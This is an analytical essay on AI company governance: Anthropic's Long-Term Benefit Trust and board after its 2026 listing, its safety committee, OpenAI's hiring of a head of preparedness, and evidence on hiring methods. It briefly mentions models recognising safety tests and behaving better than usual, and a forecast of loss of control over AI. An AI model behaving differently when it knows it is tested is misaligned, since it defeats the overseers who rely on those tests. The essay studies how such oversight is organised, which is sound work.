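Anthropic does not seem to have published a direct reply to AI Lab Watch's question about how easily stockholders could use the override. Its 2023 announcement had already defended having one, on the grounds that the trust was an experiment and that people rarely get such things right at the first attempt. This is a fair point, because without an override nobody could correct five trustees who went badly wrong and kept re-electing one another, but it does not answer AI Lab Watch's question.

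Anthropic's other statements from the period addressed the concern that the trust was too strong, rather than too weak. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, investors and customers asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them that it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. A spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee.

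### What the filings of 2026 changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The documents it filed beforehand confirm that its owners can get rid of the trust, but change which owners can do so. All seven co-founders and a majority of stockholders with votes must agree to it, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

The co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters through a company that The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* described in September. Those votes probably don't count towards overruling the trust. If they did, the co-founders could overrule it alone, but Mowshowitz writes that they can do so "with the employees", and Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, also told NPR that the two groups could ally against it. Anthropic has created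 a special class of stock for employees that votes only on certain limited matters, which may include overruling the trust.

AI Lab Watch was therefore right that an override existed, but Amazon and Google no longer look like the investors most likely to use it. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting stock. Outside investors also cannot dissolve the trust by themselves, because a single founder can stop them.

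It is uncertain whether the founders and employees would protect the trust. Tallarita gives the example of a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. NPR reported that each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion, and that employees together held an estimated $232 billion. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive almost unanimously in 2023, so the employees' consent might not be much of an obstacle if Anthropic's founders were united. The need for all seven founders to agree is a better safeguard, because one who sided with the trustees would be enough to save the trust. The founders left OpenAI together partly because of their views on safety, but they have worked closely together for years, which makes a lone dissent less likely.

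The filings also weaken the trust in a less dramatic way. It elects four of the seven directors, but for one of them it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. That article is a rewritten news summary and not a strong source, but Jesse Fried, another Harvard law professor, described a similar limit to The Irish Times. He said the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed.

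The founders control the nominating committee partly because the trust elects most of the board. This makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so the committee does not have to be independent. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). This gives her a say in whether the trust can fill the seat that gives it a majority.

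According to Anthropic's registration statement, the trust's stock carries the right to elect and remove directors, but no vote on other matters put to stockholders generally. To stop a release, the trust would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Some press accounts make the trust sound stronger than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), for example, called it opaque and said it could stop company decisions.

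The founders' special voting power is temporary, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trustees at that point will owe their seats, directly or through their predecessors, to the four current trustees.

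## Anthropic's directors and its safety and risk committee

Anthropic's trustees exercise most of their power through the directors they appoint. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, enough to delay a model or replace the chief executive if all four directors agree. But before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the trust seems to have had four directors on the board for at most seven weeks.

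### The trust's four choices

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the other three directors shortly before the listing. The common stockholders elected two co-founders, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture-capital firm Spark Capital, held the seat that Anthropic had created for investors.

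| Joined | Trust's appointee | Background | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps | Co-founder and head of the data company Confluent | Experience of building technology companies |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Leadership, philanthropy, interest in AI's effects on society |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House | Experience across technology, public service and governance |
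| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan | Physician and head of the drug company Novartis | Bringing new medicines to patients safely |

When the trust appointed Narasimhan, Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, said its role was to find directors who would ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders and its public benefit mission". Delaware law already requires something close to this of any PBC director, so the criterion does little to separate good candidates from bad ones. Shah also said that Narasimhan had spent his career "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly", a more specific claim that someone could check against Novartis's record under him.

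Anthropic (2026) gave less explanation for Liddell's appointment. It did not disclose who had chosen him, and the only person at the company to comment was Daniela Amodei, one of the executives he would supervise. She praised his record of helping organisations "when the stakes are highest" but gave no example. The trust must have appointed him, because two months later Anthropic said the trust's appointees made up a majority of a seven-member board, which is true only if he was one of them.

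None of the four directors had worked mainly on AI safety. They may also have a financial interest that the trustees lack. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to keep the trustees free of a stake in the company, but these don't apply to the directors they elect. Listed companies commonly pay directors partly in shares, and a director who owns shares can lose money when the company holds back a model.

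### A majority that lasted a few weeks

Anthropic gave the trust its seats in stages. In late 2023 the trust could elect one of the five directors. AI Lab Watch noted in 2024 that this would rise to two in July of that year and three in November. But Kreps was still the trust's only director that November, and Hastings did not join him until May 2025. The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust had four of them. The trust's directors became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined, about 17 months after the trust was due to gain the right to elect a majority.

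Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, used a later deadline. Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority by September 2027, and by that standard the majority came early. Even so, Kingston's answer to his own question of whether the trust really elected a majority was "Kinda". The two deadlines measure different things. Anthropic seems to have granted the seats on time, and the trustees were slow to fill them.

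The trustees have not publicly explained the delay. Only three of them served between April 2024 and June 2025, and all had demanding jobs elsewhere. They may also have taken time to choose carefully. But for most of those 17 months, two founders and an investor could outvote everyone the trust had chosen.

Kreps resigned in May 2026 after two years on the board, but his reason is less certain. loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest, which is plausible for someone who has run a technology company, but offered no evidence. The reason matters because a resignation over a dispute about safety, unlike a routine departure over a conflict of interest, would be a warning to the trustees and the public.

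The trust had not replaced him by October. In November, *Anthropic IPO*, a Financial Express profile of Narasimhan, still listed six directors. The vacancy left three directors appointed by the trust and three others.

Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter, according to loops. While the seat was empty, Dario Amodei could therefore have decided any ordinary question on which the trust's three directors disagreed with the other three. There is no sign that such a vote took place. The trustees gave up their board majority for at least five months, and could have regained it by agreeing on one person to fill the seat.

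### What changed at the stock-market listing

Financer's *Anthropic IPO* dates the final prospectus to 18 November 2026, the day before trading began. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic told investors the structure had no direct precedent among public companies.

The trust kept its four seats. Its directors are called Class T directors, after the single share of Class T stock that the trust holds. Investors lost their separate seat, and the other three seats are now all filled by a vote in which the founders have a majority. According to The Straits Times, a draft of the prospectus named Dario and Daniela Amodei for two of these three seats and left the third open.

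The founders' 50.1 per cent of the general votes comes from one share of Class F stock, held by Founder LLC, which they own together. The share carries no right to profits, and issuing more of the ordinary Class A shares does not dilute its votes. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their own shares and still have the same say in how Founder LLC votes.

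Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of them can decide a general stockholder vote. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other stockholders. Unlike some technology founders, Dario Amodei therefore cannot control stockholder votes alone and needs three other founders to vote with him.

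The founders' Class F share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The board will then split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report on the filing carried by KSL. This could weaken the trust just as it comes to have the most power in the company. Directors with staggered terms can normally be removed only for cause, so unless Anthropic's charter makes an exception for Class T directors, the trust might have to wait up to three years to replace one whose judgement it no longer trusted.

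### The controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires a majority of independent directors on the board and independent directors on the committees that set pay and nominate directors. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person, group or organisation holds more than half the voting power for electing directors. The exemption makes sense for a family firm, where the owners can protect their own interests.

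The trust, run by outsiders with no stake in the company, controls Anthropic, which qualifies the company for the exemption. This allows Daniela Amodei, an insider, to sit on the nominating committee, the only place Anthropic uses the exemption. The audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, and most of the board's members are also independent, according to a separate Financial Express guide to the company's ownership.

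Her seat would matter less if the committee only suggested names. But the founders reportedly control the committee, and the trust reportedly needs the committee's consent for one director. If so, the trust can fill three seats alone but needs the founders' agreement to reach a majority.

There is a reasonable case for giving the founders some say, because they know which candidates understand AI, and a director whom the executives refuse to work with may achieve little. But the founders could help by advising the trust, as they already do when it chooses new trustees. A right to refuse consent goes much further, and Daniela Amodei would use it to help decide who supervises her and her brother.

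### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose reported members are Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust appointed both, and the committee includes no executives. That is a better start than OpenAI's safety committee had in 2024, when its members included the chief executive and five of his employees.

Much less is known about the committee's powers. Reports on the filing have not described the committee's charter or mentioned a right to stop a release. The board could have given it anything from the right to read reports to the right to refuse to approve a model, and could normally take those powers back. OpenAI has promised two states that its committee can halt a release, but Anthropic has made no publicly known comparable promise.

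A few provisions in the charter would show whether the committee is a real check:

- whether its authority covers training and internal tests as well as releases
- whether it can hire its own experts
- whether safety staff can report to it without going through the chief executive
- whether it must tell the trustees when it is worried.

The last of these would require almost no resources. The trustees depend on the company for information, and two of the directors they chose sit on the committee that should hear about a danger first.

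The committee also has only two members, so it cannot form a majority when they disagree. The outcome could then depend more on the charter's wording than on either man's opinions. If the committee must approve a release, one doubtful member can hold up a model, but if it must vote to stop a release, that member needs the other's agreement.

#### What a drug-company chief brings

Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and ran drug development at Novartis before he became its chief executive. Of the four people the trust has chosen, he has the most relevant experience. Drug developers decide before a trial what result would count as failure, start with small groups of patients, and keep looking for side effects after a medicine goes on sale. A director with these habits would ask Anthropic's staff, before they ran a test, what result would make them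 hold a model back.

The comparison with medicine is limited in two ways. A dangerous drug usually harms some patients before it harms thousands, and researchers can compare those patients with people who did not take it. No such trial can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. Also, a regulator makes the final decision on a new medicine, and Narasimhan has spent his career seeking approval, whereas at Anthropic he may have to refuse it himself.

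In 2019 outsiders got a rare look at how Narasimhan handled bad news about a product. That May, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Zolgensma, a Novartis gene therapy for infants with a deadly muscle disease. The Novartis subsidiary that developed it had known since March that data from animal tests had been manipulated, but told the FDA only at the end of June. Narasimhan defended the delay, saying the company had wanted to investigate properly first. The FDA criticised the company for not telling it sooner but left the therapy on the market, because the trials in patients still supported it.

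People can reasonably disagree about how much this should count against him. The therapy saved children's lives, and a hasty report might have been wrong. But AI developers often have to decide whether to disclose an alarming result before they fully understand it, and his company waited until after approval. The trustees may have asked him whether he would do the same again, but neither they nor Anthropic mentioned it when he joined.

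He may also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic has launched a product for scientists and bought a biotechnology start-up for $400 million in stock, so Novartis is a natural customer for its models and could become a competitor. The models most useful for designing drugs may also be the most useful for designing biological weapons, so a committee member who runs a drug company has a commercial reason to want some of the capabilities he is supposed to worry about.

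#### What a former White House official brings

Liddell knows how large organisations work. He has been a finance chief, a job that involves often asking whether other people's numbers are right and who checked them. In the White House he directed a council on modernising the government's technology. He has also worked on several presidential transitions, in which people must take over dangerous responsibilities quickly and with incomplete information. He would probably be good at asking who can shut down a model at night and whom in the government Anthropic would call.

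He is also useful to Anthropic outside the committee, because he worked for Trump, who is president again, and an AI company has a strong interest in good relations with the administration. This makes it harder to tell from his appointment how much weight the trust gave to his judgement of risk, though it doesn't make him a poor choice. Outsiders can't test that judgement from anything in Anthropic's announcement.

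Neither man is likely to notice by himself that a technical test is badly designed, for example because the model could recognise the test and behave better than usual. They can hire someone who would notice, if the charter allows it. The trust could also give its vacant seat to an AI safety researcher and ask the board to put that person on the committee, which would add the missing expertise and a third vote.

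### If the trust lost confidence in the chief executive

Suppose that in 2027 Dario Amodei plans to release a new model in six weeks, and the trustees come to believe he is badly underestimating the risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that the trust still has only three directors on the board.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees would have to act through the directors they elect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy.

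The trustees might not hear about the problem in time, either. The company must warn the trust before certain actions, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. An ordinary release might not count as a transfer, because customers use the model but never receive a copy. If it doesn't count, the trustees would have to ask for information or hear of the danger from a worried director.

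The easiest step for the trust would be to talk to Amodei. It already advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. He might listen, since Anthropic has previously restricted access to a powerful model, Mythos Preview, because of its hacking abilities.

If he refused, the trustees would turn to their three directors. Hastings would be the natural person to approach first because he is the lead independent director, a role that usually includes chairing meetings without the executives. The trustees could explain their concerns to him but could not tell him how to vote. Directors must use their own judgement, and they owe duties to the company and its stockholders as well as its mission.

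#### Counting the votes

If all three directors agreed with the trustees, they could propose that the board delay the release. The Amodeis and the third director outside the trust's control might vote against the proposal, producing a tie. If the old tie-breaking rule survived the listing, Dario Amodei could then break the tie in his own favour. The directors who proposed the delay might object that his shares give him a conflict of interest. But nearly every company decision affects the value of those shares, so the objection would probably fail.

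A vote to dismiss Dario Amodei would be different because he would have an obvious conflict of interest. If he left the room and the other five directors stayed, three votes would be enough. But a board with seven seats normally needs four directors present for a valid meeting, even when one seat is vacant. Unless the bylaws set a lower number, Daniela Amodei and the other director could block the vote by staying away too.

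A fourth director would solve both problems, but appointing one is the step the founders could most easily resist. If the vacant seat is the one that requires the nominating committee's consent, the committee could reject the trust's candidate for lacking business experience or having criticised the company in public, without having to defend the release. The trust could propose someone else, but after two or three refusals the six weeks would be over and the model would have been released.

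The trust could also remove one of its own directors who sided with Amodei and elect a replacement. That would probably be lawful, but the new director would have to judge an unfamiliar technical dispute within days. It would also look as though the trustees were giving orders, and the remaining directors might resign in protest.

#### After a dismissal

If the trust gets its fourth director and all four vote to dismiss Amodei, he would lose his job but keep his board seat, because the founders elected him to it and the trust cannot remove him. His successor would report to a board that still included both Amodeis.

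His place in Founder LLC would be less secure, because a founder can lose it by quitting or being removed for "cause". If a dismissal over poor judgement counted as cause, six founders would remain, and they could split three to three. In a tie, the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes, so investors would effectively decide who replaced him as a director when his seat came up for election.

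The founders could retaliate much faster by resigning. Besides the Amodeis, they include the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and Tom Brown, who is in charge of its computing resources, according to The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*. If they left, many employees might follow. The founders and employees could also try to dissolve the trust, but any one founder could block this by refusing.

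Anthropic's lawyer assured investors in 2023 that a crisis like OpenAI's could not happen at his company. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine one there. Her view seems closer to the truth, because four directors can dismiss the chief executive at Anthropic too, and the staff and founders could respond much as OpenAI's staff did.

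Some of these obstacles are useful. The trustees might be wrong about the model, and several of the founders know far more about AI than anyone the trust has appointed. Having to persuade four other people could keep the trustees from making a hasty mistake, as OpenAI's board did when it acted before questioning the main witnesses. But if the board cannot agree and Amodei has authority to release the model, he can go ahead.

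The trustees would therefore do better to ask for a delay and outside tests than for a dismissal. A delay needs the same votes, but it keeps Amodei in his job, gives the founders little reason to resign, and does much less harm if the trustees are wrong. It also depends on the fourth seat, which the trust could fill far more easily before a dispute than during one.

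## How nonprofit chief executives and OpenAI's head of preparedness were recruited

Boards leave most decisions about risk to the chief executive and other full-time staff. Employers can test candidates for these jobs more thoroughly than OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have tested their directors, because job applicants expect to do some work to be hired. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement, spent eight months of 2023 looking for a chief executive and published much of its method. OpenAI hired a head of preparedness, who leads its assessment of whether its models could cause severe harm, less than six weeks after Altman announced the vacancy. OpenAI published little about the search apart from the job advertisement.

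### The Centre for Effective Altruism's search

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has given an unusually detailed account of its search for a chief executive, though it is not an AI organisation. In 2023 it was part of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one in the United States and one in Britain. Their boards appointed three people to run the search and recommend a candidate: Claire Zabel, Michelle Hutchinson and Max Dalton, who had previously run CEA.

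In *Suggest candidates for CEA's next Executive Director*, Dalton, Hutchinson and Zabel (2023) said they wanted someone with a compelling strategy for CEA, dedication to the mission set out in it, the management experience to carry it out, and "strong judgement, high integrity, and clear communication skills". They did not require experience in effective altruism, or even much enthusiasm for the movement as it was, because they thought that people who notice its flaws might be best placed to fix them. Judgement is harder to test than a strategy, which is fairly easy to test because a candidate can write it down, and the committee did not explain how it would recognise good judgement.

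The committee also recruited three advisers. One worked at Open Philanthropy, one ran CEA's personnel department, and the third was an executive from outside the movement who had hired and managed hundreds of people and did not want to be named.

Dalton (2023), in *Progress report on CEA’s search for a new CEO*, gave the numbers at the end of August, four months into the search.

| Stage | People |
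|---|---|
| Nominated by staff, contacts and forum readers | More than 400 |
| Approached by the committee | More than 150 |
| Spoke to the committee | About 60 |
| Applied | More than 25 |
| Wrote a strategy for CEA | About 20 |
| Had references called | About 15 |
| Under closer assessment | Fewer than 5 |

The committee had expected to approach 10 to 30 people. It ended up writing to many who would probably refuse, and some of them became top candidates. It was also more willing to contact people it didn't know, reasoning that even a small chance of finding the best candidate was worth an email.

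For the strategy exercise, the committee gave candidates background on CEA and asked them to start developing a plan. Because some candidates knew CEA much better than others, the committee paid more attention to their reasoning than to whether it agreed with them. Another early task was less useful. The committee had tested it on people with far less experience than the candidates, so it did not know how well the task would distinguish between experienced managers.

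Dalton was most pleased with the reference calls. Employers usually leave these until the end of a search, but on the advice of experienced recruiters he made them early, followed a script, and tried to speak to several people about each candidate. If an early call raises a doubt, the committee can have time to investigate it, whereas by the end the employer has usually settled on someone and has a reason to explain the doubt away.

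The committee had hoped to finish with a trial lasting several weeks. A forum reader asked how this could attract experienced executives, who normally already have jobs. Dalton replied that the committee would adapt the trial to each candidate. By August the plan for the finalists was more modest: deeper reference checks, conversations with people who worked with CEA, and time to develop their ideas.

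### Who made the decision at CEA

In December 2023 the boards announced that they had chosen Zach Robinson to lead CEA. He was the interim head of Effective Ventures' American charity and one of Anthropic's first trustees. The American charity's board formally made the decision after the British board unanimously encouraged it. Robinson recused himself throughout, according to *Zach Robinson will be CEA's next CEO*.

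Zachary Robinson recused himself from the vote on his appointment as chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, but the directors who did vote already worked with him. The Centre's *Zachary Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* (2023) gives this as one of their reasons for choosing him, saying they could "personally attest" to his leadership and judgement. Watching someone work for months provides better evidence than an interview, but it also put the other finalists at a disadvantage, because the directors had to judge them by the committee's tests and other people's opinions.

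A member of the committee later said that Robinson had been among its five to ten most promising people from the start, and that the committee had probably spent too much time on the search. But the committee hadn't known of some of the other top candidates when it began, so slightly different results could have led to a different choice. The long search also gave staff a reason to trust the decision, which they might not have had if the boards had simply appointed a colleague.

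### OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness

Altman announced the vacancy on 27 December 2025. The job paid $555,000 a year plus equity, as Rogelberg (2025) reported.

OpenAI's job advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, described a role leading the company's work under its Preparedness Framework. The new head would build tests for dangerous capabilities, work out how those capabilities could lead to harm, and coordinate safeguards. They would have a small team and ensure that test results "directly inform launch decisions". The advertisement did not mention any power to delay a launch, so the job as described was influential but advisory.

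OpenAI wanted deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, security or a related field, and experience of designing or running rigorous tests. It also wanted someone who had led technical teams or large joint projects. Two other requirements are more revealing:

- The candidate should be "comfortable making clear, high-stakes technical judgments under uncertainty". But people can be comfortable making such judgements and still make them badly, and overconfident people may be the most comfortable of all.
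- The candidate should be good at "shipping high-quality work on tight timelines". This is a reasonable thing to ask of a manager at a fast-moving company, but the head of preparedness may sometimes have to insist that the timeline is too tight.

The advertisement did not ask for experience of stopping a project or opposing a manager. OpenAI may have asked about this in interviews.

### Choosing Dylan Scandinaro

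On 3 February 2026, Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, where Scandinaro had been listed as a member of an AI safety team (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Scandinaro had joined Anthropic in May 2025. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reported from his LinkedIn profile that he had previously spent more than two years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, working on synthetic training data for its Gemini models, and had also worked at the software company Palantir.

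His career shows that he knew how AI companies build models, but much less about his experience of testing them for dangerous capabilities or what he did when a test result was inconvenient. He may have plenty of relevant experience that isn't public, since safety work at these companies is mostly confidential. When he took the job, he warned publicly of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI, so he at least shared the concern behind the role.

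Altman called the new head of preparedness "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role". This suggests that Altman met several candidates and either made the choice or approved it. OpenAI has not disclosed how many candidates there were, who else interviewed them, or whether the Safety and Security Committee had a say. Altman had a conflict of interest because the head of preparedness may have to tell him that a model he wants to release is too dangerous, so the committee's opinion would have been useful.

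The speed of the search is a weaker reason to criticise it. OpenAI had urgent work to do and may have been talking to candidates before Altman announced the vacancy. A fast search can still be careful if the employer knows what it wants to test candidates for.

### To whom the head of preparedness reports

The advertisement placed the job in the Safety Systems department but named no manager. Altman said he would work with Scandinaro "very closely", but this does not necessarily mean Scandinaro reported to him. In July 2026 the head of safety was reportedly leaving, and an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace him (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*).

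In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that the two sides agreed that different senior people were now responsible for different kinds of risk.

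Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that can improve itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. He therefore probably reports to Jain as one of several research leaders, although OpenAI's statement named only her. The statement also did not make clear whether OpenAI still had a head of preparedness.

OpenAI had advertised for a single leader to run the programme "end-to-end". About seven months later it had apparently divided much of that responsibility. This makes sense because a biologist will usually judge a biological test better than a generalist. But Constantin pointed out that no single team now had a complete overview. If a model came close to the limit in two areas at once, Jain, who has other work, might be the only person whose job was to notice.

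The change also limits how much even an excellent search could have achieved. Aleksander Madry, the preparedness team's first leader, moved to AI reasoning work, and now Scandinaro has apparently moved too. An employer can remove someone from a safety job by reassigning them, without having to claim that they did it badly. Neither move is known to have been a punishment. OpenAI could still reassure outsiders by requiring the Safety and Security Committee's consent before it appoints, moves or dismisses the head of preparedness.

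### How well hiring methods predict performance

Psychologists have studied hiring for about a century. They usually compare candidates' scores on a test or interview with their later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and a correlation of 1 means they predict it perfectly.

Estimating it is difficult because employers see the performance only of people they hired, most of whom had good scores. Researchers correct for the missing people. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, discuss how to use the revised estimates they had published in 2022, after finding flaws in the way earlier researchers made this correction. Most of the new estimates are lower. They also put structured interviews ahead of tests of general cognitive ability, as the Society for Industrial and Organizational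 Psychology explains in SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?*

The table gives the 2022 estimates for four methods. StudySmart's study guide *Revisiting selection systems* lists the first three. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the higher-scoring of two random candidates would also do the job better, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. This assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

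| Method | What the candidate does | Correlation | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Answers the same job-related questions as everyone else, scored on the same scale | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | Answers questions about the facts and methods the job requires | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | Does a piece of the job | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | Has a conversation that differs from one candidate to the next | 0.19 | 56% |

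Employers often pick the wrong person even with the best of these methods. A correlation of 0.42 means that interview scores account for about 18 per cent of the differences in performance (0.42 squared). The advantage of structured over unstructured interviews grows with the number of candidates. If an employer has 25 applicants, about as many as CEA had, and hires the one with the highest score, the new employee will on average be about as good as the fifth- or sixth-best applicant with structured interviews, and the ninth- or tenth-best with unstructured ones.

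CEA used several of these methods. The strategy exercise was a kind of work sample, and a few candidates had a structured interview. The boards' announcement mentions dozens of "blinded" work tests, in which assessors do not know whose work they are reading. Altman's remark about the candidates he had met suggests that OpenAI assessed them partly through conversations, but it may have used other methods too.

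#### Why the numbers may not apply to safety jobs

Most of this research covers ordinary jobs, and many of the studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings. Such ratings could be badly misleading for a head of preparedness, because a supervisor who wants to release models quickly might give the highest rating to someone who never asks for a delay.

The most important decisions are also rare. A salesperson closes hundreds of deals, so luck mostly evens out. A head of preparedness might face three difficult releases in several years, and nobody may ever learn whether the decisions were right. Finalists for senior jobs also tend to be similar because earlier rounds have removed the weaker candidates, which makes it harder for any test to distinguish them.

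Employers should, if anything, be more suspicious of a confident impression from an unstructured conversation, since they will get so little feedback on whether it was correct. Hough and Oswald's *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* highlights the finding that methods tailored to a particular job generally predict performance in it better. That is an argument for having candidates for a safety job work through the kind of decision they would face in it.

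### An illustration: a disputed release

The following exercise is an invented example for a head of preparedness, and nobody has tested whether it predicts good decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes between using a model inside the company and releasing it to the public. The exercise takes place between these two stages, ten days before a planned release. Each candidate gets two hours with a file containing:

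- the company's own test, which puts the model just below the limit for helping a beginner make a biological weapon
- an outside laboratory's test, which puts it above the limit in three runs out of ten
- a note from the company's biologists, who think the outside laboratory's questions contained hints
- records suggesting that the model sometimes recognised the company's test as a test
- an estimate that every week of delay would cost $150 million.

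The candidate writes one page recommending a release, a limited release or a delay. In the interview that follows, every candidate hears the same two pieces of news. The first is that the outside laboratory has removed the hints and got the same result. This is evidence about the danger, and a good candidate should take the outside test more seriously after hearing it. Then the interviewer, playing the chief executive, says that a competitor has just released a similar model and asks the candidate to approve the release today. This is mostly pressure, because the competitor's release does not make this model any safer.

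Two assessors score each candidate separately before they compare notes. They read the written page without knowing who wrote it.

| What they score | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the evidence | Trusts one test because of who ran it | Finds a serious weakness in one test | Finds the main weakness in each and proposes a check that fits the time available |
| Uncertainty | Calls the model simply safe or dangerous | Gives a probability with little explanation | Gives a probability, explains it and names a result that would change it |
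| Decision | Asks for more data with no end date | Makes a clear recommendation | Makes a clear recommendation with conditions and a date for reviewing it |
| Response to pressure | Gives in without new evidence | Keeps to the recommendation | Keeps to it and explains whom they would tell if the chief executive overruled them |

Assessors can give a candidate's recommendation a high score without agreeing with it. But this case alone probably favours cautious people, so the employer needs a second case in which a faulty test causes the alarm and a delay would leave customers without an important security fix. Someone who recommends a long delay in both cases has not shown good judgement about risk.

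The scenario also helps a company that recruits from competitors. In an interview with OpenAI, Scandinaro could have discussed a fictional model freely without describing decisions at Anthropic that he had to keep confidential.

It cannot reproduce the real stakes. Standing up to an interviewer for half an hour is much easier than standing up to a chief executive who controls your job, and clever candidates will guess what the assessors want to see. References can help with this if the caller asks about particular events:

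- "Describe a time when the candidate held up something their manager wanted. What did they know then, and what happened next?"
- "Which of their warnings turned out to be wrong, and how did they react?"
- "When did they approve something that a colleague thought was unsafe?"
- "Who disagreed with them most about that decision, and could I speak to that person?"

The last question can lead the caller to people the candidate did not pick. The caller should ask every referee the same questions and write down the answers before discussing them with the rest of the panel. A referee who can offer only general praise may not have seen the candidate make a hard decision.

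### Recruiting from a small network

CEA's search shows why organisations like to hire people they know. Dalton said Robinson had many outstanding references from people who had worked closely with him at Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures. The committee could probably interpret these references better than a stranger, because it knew some of the workplaces and perhaps the referees. A referee who exaggerates in a small community also risks their own reputation.

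But people in a small community may share the same mistaken assumptions. About half of the people CEA approached were heavily involved in effective altruism, and only about a tenth had little connection to it. Assessors who mark tests blind can't favour a friend by name, but they can still favour an argument because it resembles their own.

The ties also create conflicts of interest. A commenter who generally welcomed Robinson's appointment worried that the board might find it harder to dismiss him if he turned out to be wrong for the job, because he had been a senior employee of Open Philanthropy, which provided most of CEA's funding. The commenter also worried that Robinson's place on Anthropic's trust could make people in the movement more reluctant to criticise Anthropic, and disclosed living with two Anthropic employees.

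A forum reader called lilly asked why CEA had not given a direct role to someone with extensive experience of executive searches. Caitlin Elizondo, the adviser from CEA's personnel department, replied that Dalton had consulted about a dozen people with more experience of hiring executives and met one of them roughly every week. CEA had also paid a consultant to suggest candidates, with modest results. She thought a large search firm would have had very different ideas about what made a good chief executive, and that past advice from outside firms had often been unhelpful or harmful.

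lilly was not persuaded. She thought that if these organisations found outsiders hard to work with, they needed more practice, because only a tiny fraction of the world's talented people belonged to the movement and it had important blind spots. Elizondo's experience is a fair reason not to let a search firm write the criteria. It is a weaker reason to keep outsiders away from the assessment, and she accepted that a firm might have given useful advice on that part. An outsider does not need to understand effective altruism to notice that a panel has asked its friends easier questions.

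AI developers draw on a similarly narrow group. Scandinaro had worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic before OpenAI hired him, and Paul Christiano has helped oversee both Anthropic and OpenAI. Banning hires from competitors would exclude too much expertise. A hiring panel can instead include at least one voting member from outside the network, ask everyone to disclose ties to the candidates, and call some referees the candidate did not suggest. It can also give more weight to public work, such as research or published forecasts, which it can examine even when no panel member has met the candidate.

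## Can a published risk estimate show good judgement? Paul Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano published a statement when he joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In a footnote, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three years.

Christiano called the estimate "all-things-considered", so it presumably already allowed for the precautions he expected people to take. He also warned that the numbers were his subjective beliefs and a rough indication of how big he thought the problem was. He did not claim to have a model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

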